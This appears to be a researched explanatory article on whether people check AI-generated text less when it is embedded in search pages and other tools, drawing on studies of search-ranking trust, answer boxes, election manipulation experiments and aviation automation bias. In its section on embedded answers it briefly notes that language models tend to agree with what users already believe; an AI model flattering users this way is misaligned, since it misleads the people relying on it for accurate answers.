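# Do people scrutinize AI outputs less when they are embedded in search and other tools?

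## What does it mean to scrutinize an AI answer, and what makes one embedded?

Text written by artificial intelligence (AI) reaches people in two main settings. In a chat deployment, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, the user knowingly asks an AI system questions in a conversation. Embedded output is AI-generated text inside a product that people opened for another purpose, such as a search page, an inbox, a medical record or a code editor. The most widely seen example is probably Google's AI Overview, an AI-generated summary on the search results page, usually at the top. Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether people examine embedded text less carefully than chat answers, partly because their studies measure different things.

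Suppose someone starting a new medicine asks how often to have her blood levels tested and is told every two weeks, although the medicine can become toxic within days. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of the harmful claims that physicians listed in advance when they wrote marking criteria for health questions. In September 2026, the team put 3,611 health questions to Google and had a language model mark the AI Overviews against those criteria. Where the physicians had named a specific wrong or harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained at least one such claim. An entry in the OECD's log of AI incidents, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), describes dangerous recommendations to patients with cancer and liver disease.

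A reader who gets the two-week answer in a chat window opened the app to consult an AI. She sees one reply and can type "are you sure?" underneath. On a search page, she typed the same words into a box that for years gave her a list of links, and the answer now appears above those links under Google's name. The wording and the danger are the same in both places, but the presentation context differs. Presentation context is everything around a text: layout, position, brand, source label and how the text came to appear.

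### Scrutiny, reliance and discernment

Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into judging whether an output is right, by thinking about it or by checking it. A reader who pauses to compare an answer with what she remembers her pharmacist saying has scrutinized it, even if she doesn't look anything up. Verification is the part of scrutiny that an observer can see, such as opening a source, searching again, testing or recalculating.

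Reliance means acting on an output or adopting its answer, and overreliance means doing so when the answer is wrong. If the patient books her test for two weeks' time, she has overrelied, whether or not she trusted the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, while trust is a state of mind that only partly explains it. The paper's definition is wider, since it also covers handing over a decision that a person should have kept. Experimenters mostly measure how often people adopt wrong answers, because they can mark an adopted answer as right or wrong.

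Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people who simply comply with a highly accurate system will perform well. If the system is right nine times in ten, someone who accepts every answer will score 90% and can look like a good judge without having judged anything. We can tell careful readers from compliant ones only by how they respond to the wrong answers.

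Discernment measures this for beliefs as the gap between how credible people find accurate text and how credible they find inaccurate text. If readers rate accurate answers 6 out of 7 and inaccurate ones 3, the gap is three points. A stern warning might lower the ratings to 5 and 2, leaving the gap unchanged. The readers would then trust the product less and be more likely to reject true answers, but they would be no better at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

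### How researchers measure it, and why the measures disagree

Credibility ratings are the easiest measure to collect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked 4,927 American adults how far they agreed that a search answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and whether they would share it with a friend. The five ratings had good internal consistency. But asking for a rating prompts a judgement that someone glancing at a search page might never otherwise make.

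Clicks and time spent measure behaviour, which avoids that problem, but both are ambiguous. People may click a source because they doubt the answer, or because they liked it and want more. A long pause may mean careful thought or a confusing sentence. Li and Aral found that participants with more trust in AI search results clicked more and spent less time evaluating them. These participants would therefore seem more careful if judged by clicks but less careful if judged by time.

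Counting the errors people catch comes closer to measuring what matters, but the count also depends on what they already know. A nurse may spot the two-week mistake without effort, while a diligent layperson checks two poor websites and misses it. Some errors are also hard to score. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a language model's output can be partly correct. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, 89% of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost were for missing content, and only 11% were for stated errors. Readers can look up a claim they see, but they have little reason to look up a caveat that the answer leaves out.

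People's final answers show the outcome of any scrutiny, and one common score for them is the weight of advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes it as the degree to which people move a first estimate towards the AI's advice, or (final − initial) / (advice − initial). Someone who guesses 10, sees the AI propose 20 and settles on 15 has given the advice a weight of one half. The score requires a first guess, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a protocol with several steps of this kind. Such a protocol is awkward for embedded text because a search summary usually arrives before the reader has settled on an answer, and making her write down a guess first may well make her more wary.

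Researchers can also ask people how often they check AI answers. In the survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, while 39 people said never and 14 said always. "Some of the time" could describe someone who checks every drug dose or someone who once looked up a film date, so it is little help in predicting whether either would check the next answer.

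In this research, people's attitudes often don't match their behaviour, so a person may distrust a text and still not check it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, notes that what people reported differed from what they did in several studies. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics in AI answers, but still relied on AI more than on human experts, whom they trusted more. The paper attributes this largely to social reasons, since an AI system is easier to approach. Ibrahim and colleagues add practical motives, such as saving time and reducing workload.

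Trust still matters. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to reach the right answer when its first answer was wrong. But *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) argues that a trust score, high or low, cannot by itself establish good judgement. Good judgement means adjusting trust to evidence about the system's performance and acting in a way that fits the risk of the task.

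### What changes when an answer is embedded

"Embedded" bundles together at least five differences from chat, and it is easy to argue for each of them in either direction.

AI text is often harder to recognize when it is embedded. A chat window makes it clear that AI is answering, while a search page or word processor may show a small label or none. Warnings can also be hard to notice. Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google showed no disclaimer when it first presented users with medical advice. Pat Pataranutaporn of MIT told the newspaper that disclaimers interrupt automatic trust, which suggests that readers will check less without them. However, some people rely too much on AI because they believe it knows better than they do, and they might doubt a summary more if they took it for ordinary web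 text.

The host product's reputation also affects how much readers trust an embedded answer. Google has strict criteria for ranking health pages, and a reader who has found those rankings reliable may also trust the summary above them. That trust is partly misplaced, since Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews cited only 44.4% of the top five ordinary results and relied more on commercial health publishers. Reputation can also lower trust. Google's summaries once included advice to eat rocks and to glue cheese to pizza, and readers who remember this may be more skeptical of the next summary they see.

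Of the differences between embedded answers and chat answers, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, worry most about position. They use "presentation bias" to mean the authority that a polished answer gains from appearing at the top of the page, where the sources below can do little to counter it. But a reader who scrolls down a little may still find a hospital's page that contradicts the summary, whereas a chat answer can come with nothing to compare it to.

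People often see embedded AI answers without asking for them. Aral and colleagues found that in 2025, AI Overviews appeared on 12% of navigational searches, in which a person only wants to reach a particular website. Someone looking for her bank's login page may ignore the summary, neither scrutinizing it nor relying on it, or she may absorb a claim from it without ever deciding to consult an AI. Chat users chose to use the tool, some presumably because they already trust it, and that could make them the less careful group.

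Finally, embedded text gives the reader less chance to question it. She cannot ask a static summary where the two weeks came from. If she doubts it, she must go to another source, which is a better check than a follow-up question. The question would go to the same system that made the mistake, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models tend to agree with what the user already believes. Google is narrowing the gap between static summaries and conversational search. Its chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode, the company's conversational form of search.

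### The experiment that would isolate the setting

To find out how the setting affects scrutiny, researchers would write one set of answers and randomly assign people to read them in a chat window or on a search page. They would put the same deliberate errors in both versions to see who notices. Participants would be free to check the answers in a browser and would have some reason to care about being right.

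Identical text matters because comparing chatbot users with search engine users changes the information as well as the interface. Li and Aral make this objection to earlier experiments. When participants get different models, researchers can't tell whether the AI or the difference in content produced the result. Random assignment matters too, because people who choose to use chatbots may differ from those who don't.

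The error rate in such a study is hard to set. People who see a mistake in every second answer will soon start looking for mistakes. A realistic rate requires a great many participants, because with one wrong answer in twenty and ten answers per person, participants see an average of only half an error each. Separating the effects of the five differences would take even more participants, because switching each one on or off independently gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the interface. A simple comparison of chat with search measures only their combined effect.

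Laboratory studies also can't fully reproduce the conditions in which people read embedded output. By definition, people encounter it while doing something else, but a volunteer who knows she is in a study of search answers pays them unusual attention. Aral and colleagues want experiments of this general kind to measure confidence, correctness, clicks, time on sources and the quality of later decisions. For real-world evidence, they regard randomized trials run in partnership with the platforms as the gold standard, though these trials require the companies' consent.

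Another reason to hold accuracy constant is that checking less is not a fault if the answers are better. The share of answers that people wrongly adopt equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they miss. For example, if a search summary were wrong 4% of the time and its readers missed 80% of the errors, they would be misled in 3.2% of cases. If a chatbot were wrong 10% of the time and its users missed half of the errors, they would be misled in 5% of cases. The search readers would be misled less often despite being much less vigilant. They may even be behaving sensibly, since checking takes time and helps only when there is an error to find.

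Real AI products do differ in accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues report that AI Overviews scored slightly higher on accuracy than the language models originally tested on the same health questions, but lower on completeness than the best of those models. The models were about two years older, so the comparison cannot show whether embedded or standalone AI is more accurate now. Still, such differences mean that researchers who find less checking in one product during a field study cannot conclude that its users are careless without knowing the error rates.

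### How many people see embedded answers

Aral, Li and Zuo measured exposure to AI Overviews by running the same set of about 24,000 queries twice, a year apart, which produced 2.8 million results across 243 countries. Because the queries stayed the same, growth between the two rounds reflects Google's policies and technology, not changes in how people search. AI Overviews spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, with France, Turkey, China and Cuba among those still without them. In the United States, the share of queries that returned one rose from 42% to 67%. Worldwide, the share for Covid queries rose from 1% to 66%, although there were only 74 such queries.

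The 67% figure probably overstates what an ordinary American sees in a day. Two thirds of the test queries were questions, which trigger overviews far more often than other searches do. In the seven original countries, questions triggered them 74% of the time, compared with 15% for navigational searches. The figures also cover only what appeared on the page, so they don't measure whether anyone read the summaries.

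Use has grown since. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May, AI Mode more than 1 billion and the Gemini app more than 900 million. By September, Agnoli and colleagues got an overview for 96.4% of their health questions, though these came from a collection of chatbot conversations and were longer than typical searches. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) cites a survey in which about a third of American adults reported using AI for health information or advice. That may be an undercount, since people who read a summary at the top of a search page might not think of it as using AI.

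Google's conversational search is growing out of its embedded AI summaries. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. A search can now begin with a summary the reader didn't request and turn into a conversation she chose to have, so researchers studying Google's users have to record which one she was reading when she did or did not check the answer.

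## How far did people trust search rankings and snippets before AI summaries?

An AI Overview takes the most prominent spot on Google's results page. For decades, that spot usually held an ordinary link, and in later years it sometimes held a passage copied from a website. Experiments from that period show how much readers relied on a result's position and on Google's reputation when a person had written the text.

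### Secretly reordered results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues had Cornell University students use Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the first phase, 34 students saw Google's real rankings. They looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. Either the first result was usually better, or the students trusted Google's order.

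To find out which, the team recruited 22 more students and passed their searches through a server that could rearrange the results on the way to the screen. One group saw the normal order, a second saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges then compared the short summaries under each link and decided which looked more promising. If order had no influence, students should have picked the better summary equally often in either position. These are the pages on which a student clicked only one of the top two results:

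| Order shown | Better summary | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

When the better summary was second on a page with swapped results, students still chose the worse one above it 10 times out of 17. Quality also mattered, because they chose the top result 15 times out of 16 when it was the better one. These proportions are rough because a few students each contributed several pages.

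The students who saw reversed pages behaved as if they noticed something was off. They read more summaries before clicking, and the average position of the links they chose moved from 2.7 to 4.0. Even so, they clicked less relevant links than the other groups did. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, largely the same team, used the same three orderings in *In Google we trust* (2007) and found that students examined the degraded pages more closely but were still less successful. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found that when the right result was low on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often. Extra scrutiny, measured by time or eye movements, therefore did not make up for a bad ranking.

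A German replication in 2016 found less deference to rankings. Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, showed 25 students search results in their normal order, with the top two swapped, or in reverse order. Google's top-ranked result drew about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, 55% in second place and about half at the bottom. Position affected where the students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more effect on what they clicked.

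Most of these students were studying library and information management or related subjects, and some may have taken courses on web searching, so their behavior may not show that people in general had become wiser about Google over the decade. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves, right after each task, when they already knew which link had given them the answer. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an advantage over using outside judges, but it could make relevance seem to influence clicks more than it did.

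### The search engine manipulation effect

Search rankings may change what people believe, which is a more serious worry than losing a few seconds to a poor link. In a 2015 paper, Epstein and Ronald Robertson named this the search engine manipulation effect. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. *America's Digital Shield*, Epstein's (2023) testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, reprints the paper.

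The American participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the two on a mock search engine with 30 real results, six to a page. Everyone could open the same web pages, but one group saw those favoring Gillard first, another saw those favoring Abbott first, and a control group saw a ranking that favored neither. Afterwards the participants said again whom they would vote for.

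Epstein and Robertson counted how many people in the groups shown biased rankings backed the favored candidate before and after searching, and measured the effect as the percentage increase. The increases were 48%, 63% and 37% in three laboratory experiments with 102 people each, and 37% in an online experiment with 2,100 people.

These percentages are easy to misread because they are relative to the favored candidate's initial support. In the online experiment, that support rose from 701 to 961 of the 1,400 people in the biased groups, or from 50% to 69%. A gain of 19 percentage points is still large for one short session, but the participants barely knew the candidates. The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 general election, among 2,150 voters who knew the candidates well. The favored candidates' support rose from 728 to 805, an increase of 10.6% by the paper's measure but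 only 3.6 percentage points.

Epstein and Robertson raise the Indian figure to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who moved away from the favored candidate, reasoning that a manipulative company would not send such people biased results. This adjustment is hard to accept because removing people who moved the wrong way would produce a positive figure even if the rankings had no effect.

Few participants reported the bias in the rankings. In the first laboratory experiment, 25% did. The researchers then disguised the bias by putting one opposing result in third place on the first page. With this change, nobody reported it in the laboratory, 8.6% did online and 0.5% did in India. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are probably underestimates, because they counted only people who said something about the rankings "bothered" them and then described bias in their own words.

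Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect people. In the online experiment, the favored candidate gained 45% among those who noticed it and 36% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search order so much that visible bias looks like confirmation. But only 120 people noticed the bias, so the margin of error is wide. A simpler explanation is that people who read more of the one-sided pages have more chances both to be persuaded and to notice the bias.

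Applying these experiments to real elections requires several more assumptions. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* objects that some voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates, and that the original paper assumes an equally strong effect on every undecided voter. The original paper also acknowledges that the effect may fade within hours. Epstein told the Senate that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes in 2016, but the experiments cannot establish that because they measure how people respond to deliberately slanted rankings, not what Google showed its users.

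### Does the order persuade, or only the reading?

It is also unclear whether trust in rankings explains the result. On the slanted results pages, at least five of the first six results favored the same candidate, and participants spent most of their time on that first page. Even someone who gave no extra credit to high-ranking results would have read mostly material favoring one candidate.

In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate two ways search results might influence people's views. One is an order effect, where people give more weight to information from higher-ranked results, and the other is an exposure effect, where people move towards the majority view among the results they read. Earlier experiments could not separate the two because the favored view was both higher on the first page and more common there.

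Researchers recruited people with mild opinions on one of five debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw ten search results, with equal numbers for and against the claim, and the researchers varied how strongly the order favored one side. If order persuades people, those who saw pro-zoo pages at the top should have moved further towards supporting zoos. Most participants did change their attitudes after searching, but the change did not differ between the rankings. Further analysis suggested that people had moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. This is weaker evidence because the researchers had announced the ranking test before collecting data but added this analysis afterwards.

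The manipulation effect still holds on this account, but its cause is different. A slanted ranking can still change opinions by determining what people read, even if they don't believe a page more because it is first. Joachims and colleagues' results fit this account, since their students relied on rank to choose which link to open, and the study didn't test what they believed after opening it. Page layout alone can also affect what people read. An analysis of about 300 million clicks, cited by Epstein and Robertson, found that the last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page. The two results are adjacent in the ranking, so they are unlikely to differ much in quality, and most people don't go on to the second page.

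The null result doesn't rule out a small order effect, and order may affect mild opinions about zoos differently from a choice between two unknown politicians.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) followed people through several searches on a debated topic and found no significant differences in attitude change between its bias conditions. Some participants picked out results that agreed with them wherever those ranked, while others read opposing views and kept their opinions. People less open to conflicting opinions seemed to react more strongly when the slanted pages came at the first query. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein's group responds to doubts that the effect exists by citing a long list of partial and full replications.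 Draws and colleagues already accepted that the effect occurs, and another experiment with a slanted first page would not show whether order or exposure causes it.

### Single answers above the links

If exposure matters most, a single answer at the top of the page could influence people more than a ranking does, because some people will read nothing else. Google introduced such answers in 2014 as featured snippets, passages copied from one web page and shown above the other results. In June 2015, a search for who would be the next president of the United States returned a snippet stating that it was Hillary Clinton.

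*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of 112 million searches in which snippets appeared for 12.3% of queries. When a snippet appeared, the share of users clicking the first ordinary result fell from 26.0% to 19.6%. The paper also reports that zero-click searches, in which the user opens no results, rose from about 44% of all searches in 2016 to 65% in 2020. Some of these users accepted an answer without checking it, while others only wanted a sports score or gave up.

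The paper's own experiments measured vote change the same way as the 2015 work. In the first, 421 Americans researched Gillard and Abbott on slanted results pages, and half of them also saw an answer box with the same slant, which opened with a statement such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." The favored candidate gained 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw the box opened 21% fewer results, an average of 3.35 instead of 4.25.

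The second experiment, with 177 people, placed the slanted box above balanced results. The favored candidate gained 38.6%, although participants could open pages supporting either side and opened about as many as the control group did. Yet their ratings of the candidates' trustworthiness and likeability did not shift significantly in the favored candidate's direction. Participants may have used the box to choose between candidates when they had no stake in the election and no clear preference, or they may have voted as they guessed the researchers expected.

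In the third experiment, 1,138 people asked a simulated voice assistant questions about two candidates in Australia's 2019 election. The two biased groups got nearly identical answers, with the candidates' names swapped. The favored candidate gained 43.8% after one answer, 59.5% after four and 65.8% after six. Only 4.9% reported bias after one answer, compared with 40.7% after six. Participants could check the answers only against two short biographies, so this experiment measures persuasion rather than scrutiny.

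Noticing bias in these single answers sometimes protected people, unlike in the ranking experiments. In the second experiment, the favored candidate gained 12.5% among the 23 people who reported bias and 44.4% among the others. In the group that heard four answers from the assistant, the gains were 21.7% and 75.0%. But in the group that heard six, they were nearly the same, at 63.3% and 67.4%. Epstein and colleagues argue that people have learned to trust the order of search results in particular, so suspicion reduces the influence of a single answer more than that of a ranked list. However, the groups who noticed bias were small, and the six-answer result doesn't fit this explanation well.

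In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) draw on other researchers' 2022 and 2023 experiments on featured snippets, which examined credibility judgments and attitudes. They conclude that direct answers can strongly influence what people decide and reduce how much they explore the rest of the page, so a brief passage may shape their reasoning.

A good answer box can also increase scrutiny. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others in which people searched for information about vaccination. Those who saw more comprehensible information in a Google box beside the results ended up more knowledgeable, less skeptical about vaccination and more critical of the quality of online information. A short answer can therefore give readers the knowledge to judge other pages.

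### A sensible shortcut or misplaced deference?

People's trust in search rankings may be a sensible shortcut, since top results are usually better and comparing ten links takes time. It may also be deference that persists when the top results are worse. Such deference resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of finding and weighing information oneself.

Choosing a worse result because it is first doesn't prove deference, since the ranking may be more reliable than the reader's own judgment. Suppose a search engine puts the better of two results first with probability p, a reader picks the better one with probability q, and their errors are independent. When the reader prefers the second result, the odds that the first is better are p(1 − q) to (1 − p)q, so following the ranking is the better bet whenever p is greater than q. A reader who knows little about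 a subject may therefore be right to trust Google's ranking over her own impression.

As a rough check, the judges in the 2005 data preferred the first summary to the second on 36 of the 56 normally ordered results pages where they had a preference between the two, or 64%. By that figure, students who could pick the better summary more than 64% of the time should have trusted their own judgment over the ranking. Many probably could, since two judges with a preference agreed more than 80% of the time. This favors deference to the ranking as the explanation for the students' choices. But Google ranks whole web pages and the judges saw only summaries, so its order may have reflected useful information that neither the judges nor the students could see.

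Swapping two results shows that rank influences people, but not whether they use it as a reasonable shortcut or defer to it regardless of its reliability, because one bad page gives them little reason to drop a habit that has served them well. To distinguish the two, researchers need to vary how reliable the ranking is and let people find out. They could randomly assign participants to a search engine that usually puts the right answer first or to one that puts it in any position, and tell them after each task whether they were correct. Everyone would then see the same test page, with the better result in second place. People who had used the unreliable engine should follow the order less than the other group if they treat rank as a shortcut, and about as much if they defer to it.

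Epstein describes an experiment in which his team placed the answers to simple questions at random positions in lists of results. Politically slanted results then had less influence on the participants. This suggests that people can quickly unlearn some of their trust in rank, which supports the view that they use rank as a shortcut. The eye-tracking studies that reversed the order of results support it too, since students looked further down the page when the top results were poor. In both cases, people adjusted only partly.

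Everyday searching gives people much less correction. Epstein and colleagues estimate that about 86% of searches are for simple facts, and the first or second result reliably contains the answer. Someone who looks up a governor's name or a film's release date repeatedly finds the right answer near the top. She then trusts the top result in the same way when she searches for how often to test her blood, and if that answer is wrong, she may not find out for months.

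## Why might people check less when automation is built into a task?

Aviation psychologists studied misplaced deference to computers more than a decade before Joachims and colleagues secretly reordered search results. Aircraft makers added automated aids to reduce human error, but the aids led to new kinds of error. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. 75% of the pilots who received this advice followed it, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

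Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports another test, in which pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false engine-fire message. Researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

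### The 1999 flight experiment

A pilot who misses a warning sign while using a computer might also have missed it without one. To find out whether automation makes people less watchful, researchers need to compare the same events with and without an aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives a fuller account.

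The team asked 80 students to fly eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a map showed their aircraft passing a marked point or one of four gauges entered its red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that displayed alerts about these events, with instructions for responding, in a corner of the screen.

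The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong one on the other six. The researchers told the students in advance that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the gauges and map were always right. The students could therefore check any instruction by looking at another part of the same screen.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
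|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 missed (41%) | 0.2 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed (65%) | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

An omission error is missing an event because the aid is silent, and a commission error is following the aid when it is wrong. The omission result is stronger evidence that the aid reduced vigilance, because both groups faced the same six events without any prompt. The unaided group could not make commission errors, but they were common among students with the aid. Only one of these students made none, and nearly a quarter made all six.

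In the 1999 paper, students with the automated aid did better overall across the 100 events than students without it, despite being less watchful. The abstract states that students without automation outperformed those with it, which is true of the events on which the aid failed.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They would have looked cautious on a trust questionnaire, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The aid did not seem to free attention for other work, since the aided group tracked the circle no better and found the session just as difficult.

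In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several ways to reduce errors. Students working in pairs made as many errors as those working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference. Students who learned about omission and commission errors during training made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training and 3.3 among those who were only told they must verify. But this training did not reduce omission errors.

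The participants were students earning course credit in a basic simulator, and their aid failed far more often than a cockpit instrument normally would, so the exact rates don't carry over to airline pilots or people reading email. But later research has found the same tendency with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes smaller studies in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

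### Complacency and attention

Researchers often call poor monitoring of an automated system "complacency." In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention. Someone with several things to watch gives less attention to whatever seems to be working. If an aid has worked well, she looks at the underlying gauges less often and may miss a failure. When the aid then gives an instruction, she may follow it without looking at the gauges, or glance at them without taking in the readings.

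Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, apparently to save effort. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway, which suggests that they give the machine more authority than their own judgment.

Putting a source beside an AI answer may help someone who would otherwise not have looked, but it won't help someone who reads the source and still sides with the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues report Skitka's view that belief in the superiority of computers matters most when all the evidence is easy to see, while attention and effort matter more when evidence is harder to get. The latter probably applies to most readers of embedded text, since the evidence is usually on another page.

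Automation bias gets stronger when tasks compete for attention. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) explain that people with a heavy workload may focus on the tasks they must do by hand and neglect the automated one. Embedded output is prone to this neglect because, almost by definition, it appears while people are doing something else. However, Romeo and Conti also cite evidence that automation bias occurs even when people have only one task, and that it depends more on mental load, including how hard the output is to verify, than on the number of tasks. A chat user with a difficult medical question may therefore be just as vulnerable as someone reading a search summary.

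A long run of correct outputs also encourages people to stop checking. Such runs are common even when a system makes some mistakes. If answers are right 94% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.94²⁰, or 29%. At 99% accuracy, the chance is 82%. Romeo and Conti note that a system's first failure can badly damage trust, but only if the user notices it. Embedded AI tools can produce long runs quickly by handling many small jobs, such as completing a line of code or suggesting "Thanks, that works for me" as a reply, though frequent chat users will see long runs too.

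People also check a highly reliable system less, because they rightly expect it to work. This effect depends on how good the product is, not on whether it is embedded. But when a product is embedded, people can mistake its reliability on easy tasks for reliability in general. For example, a reader who sees accurate film dates on a search page may then trust its drug advice.

Jovchevski and colleagues, citing Parasuraman and Manzey, also note that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action instead of supporting the user's own analysis, and when users get no case-by-case feedback about confidence. A suggested email reply or line of code resembles the cockpit aid because it proposes a specific action, which the user can accept with one keystroke. A search summary usually leaves more for the reader to decide.

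Omission errors are especially relevant to summaries, because missing content was the main fault that Agnoli and colleagues found in their audit of AI Overviews. Nothing prompts the reader to look for what is missing, just as nothing prompted the students when the aid was silent. The comparison is imperfect because the students had been trained to watch for every event, whereas a patient may not know there is a warning to look for.

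### When checking is worth the effort

A simple rule shows when skipping a check is reasonable. A check saves time on average if:

(perceived chance of error) × (chance that checking finds it) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an undetected error wastes 10 minutes, and that a check takes 0.5 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Someone who thinks 10% of answers are wrong can expect a check to save 0.10 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 minutes, which is more than the check takes. If she thinks only 2% are wrong, the expected saving is 0.16 minutes, which is less than the check takes. Checking breaks even at a perceived error rate of 6.25%.

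An interface can alter this calculation by changing how long a check takes. If a source opens beside the answer and takes 0.1 minutes to read, checking is worth the time even at a 2% error rate. But it isn't worthwhile even at 10% when the user has to leave a half-written document and spend a full minute checking. Embedding could therefore increase or reduce checking, depending on where the product puts the evidence.

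The rule uses the perceived chance of error, which may be wrong. If the true rate is 10% and the reader believes it is 2%, she skips checks that would have saved her a net 0.3 minutes each on average. She can keep underestimating the rate for a long time, because checking is one of the main ways she would discover her mistake.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefits of doing so, often without being aware of it. To test this, they asked participants to find the correct exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so tracing it would expose the error.

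In an experiment with 340 people, those who saw only the AI's suggestion followed wrong advice more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work, but not in the easy or medium ones, even though the team had expected it to help in the medium ones. In other experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. People also followed wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned them more money.

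This is good evidence that overreliance depends on the effort and rewards involved. But the participants had already practiced with the AI and seen it make mistakes, and their whole task was to decide whether to accept its answer. Someone looking for a phone number may glance at a summary without ever considering whether to check it.

The flight experiment suggests that people don't skip checks solely because they have deliberately weighed the effort against the benefit. The students believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong, and they could check each one with a glance. They may have decided that mistakes didn't matter because nobody could crash. Or tracking the circle may have kept them so busy that they pressed the button before they thought about checking.

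The follow-up results fit the rule better. Teaching students about automation errors may have raised their estimate of the chance of a mistake, while the word "Verify" changed neither the chance nor the cost. But this interpretation was made after the results were known, and Skitka did not design the experiment to test it.

### Algorithm aversion

People also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion. MIT's *How we really judge AI* traces much of the interest in it to a 2015 paper which found that people are less forgiving of errors by AI than by humans. Companies seem to take the risk seriously. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) give the example of Stitch Fix, a clothing service that combines algorithms with human stylists but draws customers' attention to the stylists by putting a personal note from one in every box.

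In their experiments for *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg and colleagues instead found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people across a range of estimation and forecasting tasks.

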